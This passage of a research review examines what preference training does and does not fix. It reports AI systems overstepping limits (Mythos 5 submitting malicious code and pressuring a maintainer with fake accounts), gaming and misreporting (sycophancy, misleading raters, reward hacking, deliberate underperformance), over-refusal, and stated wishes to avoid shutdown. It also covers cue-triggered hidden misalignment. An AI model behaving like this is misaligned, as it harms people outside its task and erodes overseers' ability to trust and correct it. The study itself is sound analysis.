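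New comparisons probably account for some of that gain. To isolate the effect of separate judgements, the researchers had workers relabel the first round's replies with a single overall preference, then trained a policy on those labels. The policy became more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than with separate scores. Workers agreed with one another on 61.65% of the overall preferences, compared with 69.00% of the separate helpfulness judgements and 66.53% of the safety judgements. The researchers also tried seven fixed values of the weight λ, from 0.01 to 100. The extreme values improved one quality at the expense of the other, and the moderate ones still did worse than the adjustable weight.

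The method limits only the average cost. A very safe reply has a strongly negative cost and can offset a harmful reply elsewhere, so a policy can meet the limit while still writing some harmful replies. The main results also don't include a test of over-refusal. The evaluation prompts came from the safety categories, public datasets and red-teaming, so a higher helpfulness rating on them doesn't show how the model treats innocent requests that sound dangerous.

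### Written principles and their reasons

Anthropic next replaced the human harmlessness choices. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) reports that the earlier assistant often refused to discuss controversial questions, and that one objectionable request could make it evasive for the rest of the conversation. The researchers attributed this to crowdworkers rewarding evasive answers.

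The new method begins with a policy trained only to be helpful. The policy answers a red-teaming prompt, criticises its answer according to a written principle, and rewrites it. Anthropic trains a model to imitate the rewritten answers. That model then writes pairs of replies to harmful prompts, and a language model picks the reply that better fits a principle. Anthropic trains a preference model on these automated choices and on human choices about helpfulness, then uses it in a final stage of reinforcement learning.

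Crowdworkers rated the resulting policy as more harmless than Anthropic's earlier ones, and it was more likely to explain its objections than to avoid the subject. Unlike in earlier tests, though, Anthropic told workers to prefer a reply that explained the harm over an evasive one when both were harmless, so some of the improvement may come from better instructions. Over-optimisation also returned in a new form, with policies trained for too long adding stock phrases to most replies to red-teaming prompts, assuring users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

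In January 2026, Anthropic published *Claude's new constitution*, which replaces a list of separate principles with explanations of why Claude models should behave in certain ways, though it keeps firm rules for some especially dangerous cases. Its reasoning applies to the 2022 therapy problem. It warns that a model taught always to recommend professional help for emotional topics, even when this doesn't serve the user, might conclude that it cares more about protecting itself than about helping people.

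### How often current models refuse

Anthropic's recent models rarely refuse harmless requests in the company's own tests. *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety*, a commentator's review, gives Anthropic's figures for three models from 2025. Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of harmless requests on sensitive topics, Opus 4.1 refused 0.13% and Sonnet 4.5 refused 0.05%. Opus 4.5 also responded appropriately to 99.78% of harmful requests. On the bell-curve calculation above, the two Opus 4.5 rates would put safe and unsafe requests more than five standard deviations apart, although the prompts were probably easier to classify than those in XSTest. All three models came out before the January 2026 constitution, so it can't explain their low refusal rates.

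In June 2026, Anthropic reported "very low rates of over-refusal" for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and in July it placed Opus 5 among the recent models that refused harmless requests least often. A later model, Mythos 5.1, also rarely refused harmless requests, but Anthropic found it handled single harmful requests somewhat worse than other recent Claude models.

*RefusalBench* (2026) gave models from many companies the same prompts about biological research, some harmless and others with possible dangerous uses. Refusal rates ranged from under 1% for three models, including Llama 3.3 70B, to about 95% for Kimi K2.6. Three models refused more than half of the prompts written as legitimate research requests. A low overall rate isn't necessarily good, since a careful model might refuse some of the dangerous prompts, but refusing most of the legitimate ones is excessive. Because the prompts were identical,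 such large differences must come largely from how companies build their models.

Developers can also move the decision to refuse out of the model. Bai and colleagues tried an early version of this in 2022. They measured how far a prompt's internal representation in a language model lay from those of the helpfulness prompts, and treated distant prompts as suspect. Given one harmful and one helpful prompt, the best version ranked the harmful one as more distant about 85% of the time without using any harmful examples. Ten harmful examples raised this to 94%. Without such examples, the method detects how unusual a prompt is, so it could also flag harmless requests.

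Fable 5 uses separate classifiers, programs that sort requests into categories. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, these classifiers screened every prompt for questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or AI model engineering, and flagged prompts never reached Fable 5. In Anthropic's own apps, an older model answered them instead, while developers using the API received a refusal unless they had set up an alternative. A test of the model alone would miss these refusals.

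Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* describes the filters as quite sensitive and quotes Anthropic's early figure that more than 95% of sessions never switched to the older model. Up to one session in twenty therefore switched at least once, though the figure doesn't show how many switches were mistakes. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the next version, reports fewer false alarms than at Fable 5's launch.

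### Leaving harmlessness out

Developers sometimes want a "helpful-only" model, one that never refuses, for instance to find out how much a system could help someone attack a computer network. Researchers who examined five such models in 2026 found side effects beyond a willingness to answer harmful requests. Three sometimes gave disturbing answers to ordinary questions, and one of those three models suggested crimes and said it wanted world domination. Most of the five supported users who expressed delusions. Two often expressed regret when asked about harmful answers they had just given, which suggests that the training had changed their replies without giving them a consistent character.

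Training ordinary assistants to comply with harmful requests reproduced many of these problems. Training on the same amount of harmless data did not, so the compliance examples were probably responsible. Adding training on a written description of a helpful-only character reduced most of the problems, but the models still often agreed with delusions.

These models learned from examples of compliance with harmful requests, which are rare in the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. Training without the harmlessness part is more like another of the researchers' experiments, in which they taught base models to follow instructions using only harmless maths problems. Some of the resulting models still often refused harmful requests. The audit's models, built on much older base models, refused at most 1.4% of unsafe prompts after training on the helpfulness part alone. Recent base models may therefore tend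 to refuse harmful requests even before training on human preferences.

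## Errors that raters do not notice and answers that flatter them

Raters can penalise only the errors they notice. When a rater misses an error and picks the reply that contains it, the dataset records that reply as the better one. Researchers worry that training on such choices teaches models to write convincing answers rather than correct ones, and to agree with users who are mistaken.

1. The preference model learns to predict which reply raters choose.
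2. Raters choose the reply that looks better to them, given what they know and how long they have.
3. Some wrong replies look better than the correct alternative.
4. In those cases the preference model scores the wrong reply higher, so training makes the policy write such replies more often.

Step 1 is well supported because the scores of Anthropic's helpfulness models closely matched workers' choices on ordinary comparisons. Step 2 is almost true by definition, and step 4 follows from the formula for the ideal policy, as long as the starting model sometimes writes such replies. Most of the disagreement is about step 3. Nobody disputes that some wrong replies look better, but raters also recognise the truth much of the time, and training on HH-RLHF made Anthropic's large models more truthful on TruthfulQA. It is still unclear how often raters prefer wrong replies, and on what kinds of question.

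### Mistakes in Anthropic's own data

Anthropic did not expect its workers to check many facts. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, they often preferred replies containing web links that did not work, which they could have discovered by clicking. Even a broken link makes a reply look well sourced, so a preference model trained on these choices can learn to reward the appearance of a source.

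The preference models made a similar mistake on a separate set of test pairs, each with a better and a worse reply. The largest model picked the better reply in 86% of pairs, while people averaged 75%. But it was confidently wrong about three pairs. In each, the better reply admitted ignorance, while the worse one sounded thorough but was subtly misleading.

The worst case was the false account of US presidential elections that Anthropic's researchers had written. It correctly explains that states choose electors and that nearly all states give every elector to the candidate who wins the state, but it puts the total number of electors at 270 and the number needed to win at 250. The real figures are 538 and 270. Someone who vaguely remembers that 270 is important could easily miss the error.

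People wrote the false account, so the example doesn't show how often a policy would produce such a reply. Preferring it is also understandable, because most of the explanation is accurate and "I don't know" helps nobody. Still, the workers' general tendency to reject replies that express uncertainty would push scores in favor of replies like the false account.

Because human raters miss subtle errors, Bai and colleagues suggested that developers may not want to rely on human feedback to teach honesty, or anything else for which human judgement isn't the best source of information.

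### How much the data favour agreement

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined whether the preferences in HH-RLHF favor sycophantic replies. They sampled 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part and had GPT-4 compare the two replies in each on 23 features, such as truthfulness, politeness and agreement with the user's beliefs. They then used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen when the other features were equal. The model correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about the same share as Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter preference model.

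No single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, for example from 50% to 56%. Agreement with the user was consistently among the strongest predictors, although an authoritative tone mattered more in some versions of the analysis. Truthful replies also had an advantage, and truth conflicts with agreement only when the user is wrong.

The analysis did not separate users who were right from users who were wrong, even though agreeing with someone who is right is good behaviour. GPT-4 supplied the truthfulness labels and may have missed some of the errors that the workers missed.

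In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, researchers at Meta addressed the first problem. They found 18,060 comparisons in HH-RLHF in which the user made a claim. A language model judged whether each claim was sound and rated how far each reply agreed with it, on a scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The model's judgments matched the researchers' majority verdict on 92% of 299 test items.

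The chosen reply was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5% of the comparisons, less agreeable in 24.9%, and equally agreeable in the rest. Excluding ties, raters chose the more agreeable reply 59% of the time. The table shows the difference between the first two percentages for several kinds of claim, and for two other datasets.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
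|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Factual, correct | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Factual, disputed by experts | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Moral or interpersonal, disputed | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Moral or interpersonal, mistaken | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

HH-RLHF's raters strongly prefer agreement when the user is right about a fact, but barely prefer it when the user is wrong about a moral or personal matter. Their preference also falls from 12.5 points for low-stakes claims to 2.9 points for high-stakes ones. Chatbot Arena's voters show the opposite pattern in both comparisons. The Meta researchers conclude that these results weaken the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter because raters like agreement.

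Even when raters choose well, a preference model may learn to reward agreement whether or not the user is right. This can happen if most users in the data are right, because correct replies then usually agree with them. The Meta researchers suggest rebalancing datasets to include enough cases where the right reply corrects the user.

### How a small bias grows during training

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training makes a model more likely to agree with a mistaken user. Take one prompt containing a false belief, and let p be the share of the starting model's replies that endorse it. Under the ideal policy, this share changes by

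p(1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here β is again the weight of the KL penalty, m₁ is the average of exp(score/β) over replies that agree with the user, m₀ is the same average over replies that don't, and Z is the average over all replies. Agreement becomes more common whenever m₁ is larger than m₀.

Suppose a model endorses a user's mistake 40% of the time, and the preference model scores every endorsement half a point above every correction. At β = 0.25, the ideal policy endorses the mistake 83% of the time. If corrections score half a point higher instead, it does so 8% of the time. The same amount of training can therefore make a model much more or much less sycophantic, depending on which kind of reply scores higher.

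Agreement with a mistake can grow even when corrections score higher on average. Suppose corrections score 0 and 99% of endorsements score −0.5, but the other 1% are persuasive enough to score 2. At β = 0.25, the ideal policy would endorse the mistake about 95% of the time.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether public reward models favor replies that agree with a mistaken user. They took questions with known answers and added either a user's mistaken belief or an unjustified challenge to a first answer. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that kept to the facts. The reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. When the researchers generated several replies and kept the one with the highest score, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the others.

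This pattern may explain why Sharma and colleagues found mixed effects in Anthropic's own models. They tracked three behaviors: praising a text more when the user likes it, changing an answer to fit the user's opinion, and repeating a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. In a 52-billion-parameter assistant whose preference model was trained partly on HH-RLHF, the first two increased during reinforcement learning, while the third showed no clear trend. In Claude 2, a later assistant, the first and third increased. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training probably contribute as well.

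HH-RLHF may be especially prone to this bias because the worker who wrote each message also judged the replies. A worker who holds a false belief may reveal it in a question and then prefer the reply that repeats it. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that such data produce more sycophantic models than data in which someone else judges the replies, but they have not tested this.

### Persuasive falsehoods

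Sharma and colleagues also tested raters who had not written the prompts. They collected 266 common misconceptions, such as the belief that brown sugar is healthier than white, and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. For each prompt, they generated 4,096 replies agreeing with the user and kept the one a preference model scored highest. They then compared it with truthful replies.

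Claude 2's preference model scored a false reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction higher if it also explained the user's mistake, but on the hardest misconceptions the false reply still won 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also mostly preferred the explained correction, though less often as the misconceptions became harder.

These percentages don't apply to ordinary conversations, where replies are rarely chosen as the most persuasive of 4,096. But they support step 3 of the argument, and reinforcement learning also searches for replies with unusually high scores. When the researchers used Claude 2's preference model to pick the best of 4,096 replies from a model told to be sycophantic, about 75% of the picks on the hardest misconceptions were sycophantic. A perfect judge of truth would have reduced this to about 25% with the same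 replies.

### Whether training makes errors harder to catch

A policy might also learn to make errors that people are less likely to notice. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two small models and about 150 hours of human evaluation, but did not use HH-RLHF.

One model answered two-choice questions about long passages and argued for its answer. The researchers trained it with PPO, using a reward model based on either human judgements of similar arguments or votes from Chatbot Arena. They trained the other model to write programs and rewarded it when a program passed its two easiest tests, which imitated the quick checks people tend to run. Experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer, and students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program.

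Training raised people's approval of the models' work by 6 to 14 percentage points but hardly improved its accuracy. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with the reward model based on similar arguments, and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the one based on Chatbot Arena. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests.

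In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later cast serious doubt on these results. They found major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they fixed the bugs in one of the experiments and reran it, they found no evidence for the original claims.

Chandna and colleagues still accept that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people. They criticize only one study and repeated only one of its experiments. But that study provided the most direct evidence that ordinary preference training makes mistakes harder for people to catch, so the claim now rests mainly on the theoretical argument and the tests of persuasive falsehoods.

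### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably made the problem worse because it can favour agreeable replies.

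OpenAI did not catch the problem in its usual tests. Automated evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the positive results. It launched the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

The case shows that new data do not solve this problem. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings came from ChatGPT's own users rather than an old, fixed dataset, yet they appear to have rewarded flattery. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". People usually rate a reply before they know whether its advice will work, so collecting ratings more often would not correct for this.

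Flattery also has causes other than the ratings. The Meta researchers gave 14 models a description of the user just before a question, and inappropriate agreement rose by about seven percentage points. Better preference data might make a model less sensitive to such descriptions, but HH-RLHF has no user profiles to learn this from.

### Better raters and fact-checking

Time may matter more than expertise, though hiring experts should help when ordinary workers lack the relevant knowledge. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' reading task were mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, and they earned a bonus for correct judgements. With three minutes per question, they still misjudged more than 40% of the answers from the model that had not yet had the disputed training. The correct answers to the same questions came from groups of three to five people with no time limit. Developers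 can rarely give every training example that much care.

Sharma and colleagues suggest aggregating the preferences of more people, but this can't correct a misconception that most raters share. Developers also can't solve the problem by hiring better raters if a model can do work that the best experts can't evaluate.

Fact-checking would have caught the dead links and the wrong number of electors. Anthropic's workers had little reason to check them, and Sharma and colleagues deliberately kept their raters offline, so neither result shows how well people judge when they can look things up. Bai and colleagues point to WebGPT and GopherCite, two systems from 2021 and 2022 that combine human feedback with searches for supporting text. They think this approach helps models represent evidence faithfully but won't be enough to make them honest about themselves. For example, a search can't confirm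 that a model has done the work it describes.

Checking an answer against its source does not always reveal an error. Some of the wrong answers in Wen and colleagues' study quoted real sentences from the passage, chosen to support the wrong conclusion, and even evaluators who checked them against the text found them hard to judge. For a new scientific result or a large piece of software, there may be no published source to check.

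### Help from other models

Developers can also give raters an AI assistant. Wen and colleagues list assistants that split a task into smaller parts, write tests for a program, criticise an answer, or debate another model in front of the rater. They note that most researchers had not tested these aids on subtle, misleading errors, which matter most here.

An assistant helps a rater only if it finds the error and the rater can tell that its criticism is right. Checking one specific criticism is often easier than searching a whole answer for errors, for instance when the criticism names an input that makes a program crash. It is harder when the criticism depends on knowledge the rater doesn't have. If the assistant and the policy were trained similarly, they may also overlook the same mistakes.

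Some developers replace human raters with a model, but well-meant grading instructions can still introduce a bias. The Meta researchers searched for values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that could lead an automated judge to favour sycophancy. They then trained a small Llama model using grading instructions that either emphasised or suppressed those values. Emphasising them raised inappropriate agreement by about three percentage points. Randomly chosen values had effects in both directions, so automated judging doesn't always encourage flattery.

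As a simpler change, Sharma and colleagues placed a short exchange before each conversation given to the preference model, in which the user asks for honest answers and the assistant agrees to give them. The same preference model then selected less sycophantic replies, so it must have been able to detect some of the flattery that it normally rewarded. The exchange can't help with errors that the preference model doesn't detect.

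Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any reply that agrees with a mistaken user. They prove that a penalty of the right size keeps agreement at the starting model's level while changing the trained policy as little as possible. In the earlier example, where endorsements scored half a point higher, the penalty would be half a point. To apply the penalty, developers must know when the user is mistaken and have a reliable way to detect agreement. A policy could also learn to endorse a belief in ways the detector misses, such as choosing facts selectively.

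### Rewards checked against known answers

For some tasks, developers can avoid human judgement by rewarding only answers that pass an objective check, such as a program's tests or a proof checker, so persuasive writing earns no reward if the answer is wrong. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for answers that were actually correct, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The bugs in the study's code make this comparison less certain too, but the reasoning behind it is sound.

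An automatic check has to cover everything that matters. Wen and colleagues' programming reward was also automatic, but it used only the two easiest tests, and the model learned to pass simple tests with faulty programs. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but usually failed the evaluator's first test.

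Most conversations in HH-RLHF have no such check. A developer can verify the number of electors, but not whether a reply gave good advice about a quarrel or explained an idea at the right level. Developers can train on checked answers where they exist and on human preferences elsewhere, but they then rely on preferences for the questions where nobody has a reliable way to test the answers.

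## Behaviour that comparisons of chat replies do not reach

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* acknowledges that it studied its models' average behaviour, not their worst-case behaviour. It also raises the concern that the training might align models only "on the surface". A model could win most comparisons of chat replies and still fail in situations that the data do not contain, misbehave only when a certain cue appears, or give good replies for bad reasons.

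### Average behaviour and the worst case

Reinforcement learning maximises the average score over the training prompts, so rare situations have little influence on the result. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is dangerous, and the policy's reply to it scores ten points below a good one. Correcting that reply raises the average score by 0.001 points. Making every reply slightly more cheerful would raise the average by the same amount if it added 0.001 points to each.

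Ordinary testing has the same weakness. A model that misbehaves in one conversation in 10,000 has a 90% chance of getting through 1,000 random test conversations without a failure. If it then holds a million conversations a day, it will misbehave in about 100 of them. Red-teaming comes closer to the worst case because people search for failures, but they find only the kinds they think to look for. Determined users can still get harmful replies out of models that have had extensive safety training.

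The KL penalty doesn't solve this problem because it too is an average. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) cites Casper and colleagues (2023) for the point that limiting average KL divergence may not prevent harmful changes on rare, adversarial or unfamiliar inputs. For example, if a policy matched its starting model exactly on 999 of 1,000 prompts and had a KL divergence of 20 on the last one, its average KL divergence would be only 0.02.

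### Situations the data do not contain

The assistant in HH-RLHF could only reply with text. Many current models also work as agents, which use tools and take many steps towards a goal. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) points out that an agent can do harm directly, whereas a chatbot can do harm only through its user.

In one of Plaut's test tasks, a user whose disk is almost full asks the agent to delete files to free as much space as possible. Refusing would be useless and deleting everything would be disastrous, so a good agent first finds out which files matter. An agent learns little about how to do this from comparisons between answering and refusing.

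Plaut tested 19 open models on such tasks, using language models to simulate the tools and grade the results. All 19 scored poorly on safety, typically acting at the first opportunity instead of gathering information. At least four had received safety training from their developers, so Plaut suggests that such training may not carry over to complicated work with tools.

Developers could collect comparisons of agents' actions as well as chat replies. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) gives a reason to expect slow progress. The researchers trained some models to imitate a safe teacher and others to imitate one that ignored safety. Both groups learned the training tasks about equally easily, but the models with the safe teacher had much more trouble with new tasks. The paper attributes this to the complicated way safe conduct depends on the task. Deleting a file,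 for example, may be harmless in one task and ruinous in another, so more training on a limited set of tasks may not be enough.

### An agent that acted against its own judgement

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos 5 by having it try to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards used in Anthropic's general releases were off. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reports that the attempt caused no real harm.

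During the attack, Mythos 5 described the maintainer as a simulated character. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether correcting that belief would have stopped the attack. On long tasks, a model's software periodically replaces the record of earlier work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the model continue, with another program simulating the internet, or asked it directly about the attack.

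With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in only three of 25 runs. The model followed a direct order most of the time, but it did not act on facts that could have led it to the same conclusion.

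Six of the seven models compared often continued the attack in circumstances where they said it would do harm. This result depends partly on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between what the models said and did in only three of them, all from Anthropic.

The researchers also ran a broader test with 100 simulated hacking tasks. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task in 60% of runs, compared with 32% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 8% or less for the six other models. The behaviour was therefore not limited to one incident.

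Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may generalise less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but they could not test this because they lacked details of the training. The incident does show that a model can give good answers about a harm and still cause it. It cannot show that preference training on chat replies caused the attack, or that an assistant trained only on HH-RLHF would behave the same way, because Mythos 5 has had far more than that kind of training.

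### Misbehaviour that appears only on cue

Further training can also remove bad behaviour from ordinary conversations while leaving it in place elsewhere. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) studied this in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Earlier work had found that a model trained to write insecure code without warning the user may also start to praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice. The researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to general misconduct "emergent misalignment".

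The researchers trained the models on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. The conversations used prompts from the first helpfulness batch of HH-RLHF, with new replies by GPT-4.1. The researchers then asked the models general questions, such as how to make money quickly, and checked how often the answers were misaligned. In some runs, they added a cue from the coding data by asking for the answer as a piece of Python text.

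| Model | No cue, up to 90% insecure code | Coding cue, 20% insecure code | Coding cue, 90% insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

A developer who asked only the plain questions would have thought these models almost entirely safe. The request for Python text was harmless, and the questions had nothing to do with programming.

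The cue can also be a topic. The researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained poison. The model then gave no misaligned answers to a remark about being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the remark was about a fishing trip.

In another experiment, the researchers trained the models on insecure code and then on helpful conversations, as a developer might to repair a faulty model. After training on 10,000 conversations, the models could pass the standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt contained cues related to code.

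Training adjusts a model only on the prompts in the dataset. If a coding cue never appears in those conversations, a model that behaves badly only when the cue is present can fit the data as well as one that always behaves well. Which one training produces depends on how the model generalises.

The experiments trained models by imitation rather than reinforcement learning and did not use the human choices in HH-RLHF. But Dubiński and colleagues note that a 2025 Anthropic study found context-dependent misalignment in a model trained with RLHF. That study concerned reward hacking, in which a model learns to get a high score without doing the task as intended. There, chat-style preference training improved the model's behaviour more in chat than when it acted as an agent.

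In the experiments on insecure code and poisoned recipes, the researchers planted the bad behaviour themselves. Those experiments therefore show that further training can hide such behaviour, but not how often it arises in practice. This limitation applies less to Anthropic's study, where the model learned to cheat through reinforcement learning. Large training sets may also contain bad examples that nobody has noticed, and a developer who doesn't know about them won't know which cues to test.

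Hidden misbehaviour is not inevitable. Researchers studying helpful-only models in 2026 looked for cues that would bring out hidden misalignment in the models they had trained on a written character, and found none that worked consistently. Dubiński and colleagues found that training on benign data lowered the rate of misbehaviour even when the cue was present, so it is still worth doing.

### Motives that good replies cannot reveal

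A preference model scores text, so two policies that write the same replies get the same scores. Suppose one assistant refuses to help with a poisoning because it values the victim's life, and another refuses because raters have rewarded refusals. If both write the same refusal, raters have no basis for preferring the first. The two assistants might act differently only in situations where nobody was likely to check, and the dataset would contain no comparisons from those situations.

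Researchers can ask a model what it wants. Perez and colleagues (2022) used language models to write many such questions. Their paper, *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, reports that training with human feedback made models express a stronger desire to avoid being shut down, which was one of its examples of more RLHF making a model worse.

A model's stated wish is weak evidence of a motive, because the model may be repeating what people have written about AI or playing the character that the question suggests. The opposite answer is also weak evidence, because if raters preferred replies in which the assistant accepted being shut down, training would make such replies more common regardless of how the model would act as an agent. Mythos 5, for example, gave the right answer about its attack but continued the attack.

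More recent tests measure conduct as well as words. In one, a model does simple arithmetic after learning that a good result would interfere with a goal it has been given. The 2026 study of helpful-only models found that a helpful-only version of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 deliberately did badly much more often than the standard version. The standard version's better result may show only that it recognised the test, because it often wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a test and rejected its premise. The result is therefore not clear evidence that ordinary safety training gives a model better motives.

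Järviniemi and colleagues met the same difficulty. Anthropic's later models attacked far less often than Mythos 5, and the two newest models tested had rates of 0.3% or lower. These later models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs. The researchers could not tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from recognising the test.

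A model that recognises a simulation doesn't always behave well. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tools were returning invented results, yet it tried to deliver malicious code in about a third of them. Its conduct is harder to interpret because it was right about the tools, but the targets of that code were still outside its instructions.

Another approach is to read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. Järviniemi and colleagues relied heavily on this reasoning and say they could not have understood the incident without it. But depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs in which the model continued the attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

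The reasons models do give can also mislead. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, in 90% of its answers it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was simulated, though many human programmers keep such files. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, and every one supported the conclusion that would let the model continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training favoured conclusions that helped the model complete its tasks.

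### Whether later training erodes the gains

Preference training on chat replies is rarely the last step today. Many developers then train their models to reason at length or use tools, often with rewards for correct answers. Kini and colleagues compared two groups of open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, one trained to follow instructions and the other trained to reason. The reasoning models had learned by imitating written reasoning, by reinforcement learning, or by imitating a stronger model (distillation).

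| Measure, with a neutral prompt | Instruction-following models | Imitating reasoning | Reinforcement learning | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score | 17.7% | 41.9% | 31.4% | 20.3% |
| Stereotyped replies | 4.9% | 4.5% | 14.4% | 10.5% |
| Refusals of harmless ethics questions | 0.5% | 82.7% | 15.8% | 32.0% |

Most, but not all, of the figures are worse for the reasoning models. When the prompt included examples of protecting private data, the distilled models leaked such data 5% of the time, compared with 22% for the instruction-following models. The models trained to imitate written reasoning leaked it 83% of the time. They also refused about three quarters of a set of questions about current events and answered almost none correctly, so their training may have damaged them generally, not just made them less safe.

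Not all the comparisons show the same model before and after further training, either. DeepSeek built its distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model on a base model for mathematics, whereas the baseline here is an instruction-following model. The mathematics model had no preference training, so distillation can't have eroded it. This weakens the evidence that distillation erodes preference training, though the table still shows that a model can reason better and behave worse.

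Kini and colleagues suggest that reasoning models behave worse when they have moved further from the baseline, measured by KL divergence. Their figures support this only loosely. On toxicity prompts, the 1.5-billion-parameter models had similar KL divergences, 357 for the one trained by distillation and 346 for the one trained by reinforcement learning, but distillation raised average toxicity far less than reinforcement learning did. KL divergence also adds up over every word, so long written reasoning can produce a large figure even when the final answers have changed little. The researchers describe the measure as a diagnostic, not a proof of cause.

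Training models to search the web can cause similar damage. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (2025) found that this training consistently made instruction-following models less safe when a prompt triggered a search, and that one harmful search led to others. The researchers also found a direction in the model's internal numbers that corresponded to harmful searches. Penalising movement in that direction during training restored the original level of safety within 200 steps, with 0.3% more computation and no loss of accuracy on ordinary questions.

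The best evidence that preference training can last comes from Plaut, who used DPO to train four open models for safety as agents and then for helpfulness. The measure of persistence was

(safety after both − safety after helpfulness training only) / (safety after safety training only − safety after helpfulness training only)

The average result was 0.84, on a scale where 0 means the second round of training removed all the benefit of the first and 1 means it removed none.

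The design made the effects of safety training somewhat more likely to persist, because the DPO penalty in the second round kept each model close to its safety-trained version. Developers often use such a penalty, so the setup is realistic, but a weaker penalty or longer training might erase more of those effects. Across all training methods, safer models were less helpful. This was true even when models were trained for safety and helpfulness at once, although the data contained examples that scored well on both.

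These results suggest that later training often damages earlier gains but doesn't have to, especially when developers measure the damage and train against it. Results from small models may overstate the problem. Kini and colleagues tested no model with more than 14 billion parameters, and *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* cites earlier work showing that larger models are much less prone to forgetting what they have learned.

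### Fixable and fundamental limits

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper et al., 2023) separates problems that better versions of the method could solve from problems that require something else. Missing situations are partly of the first kind, since developers can collect comparisons of agents at work and of replies to unusual prompts. But Casper and colleagues count it as a fundamental problem that a policy can behave badly in use even if every reward it received in training was correct. Hidden cues and bad motives are problems of this sort, because perfect judgements of the visible replies would not expose them.

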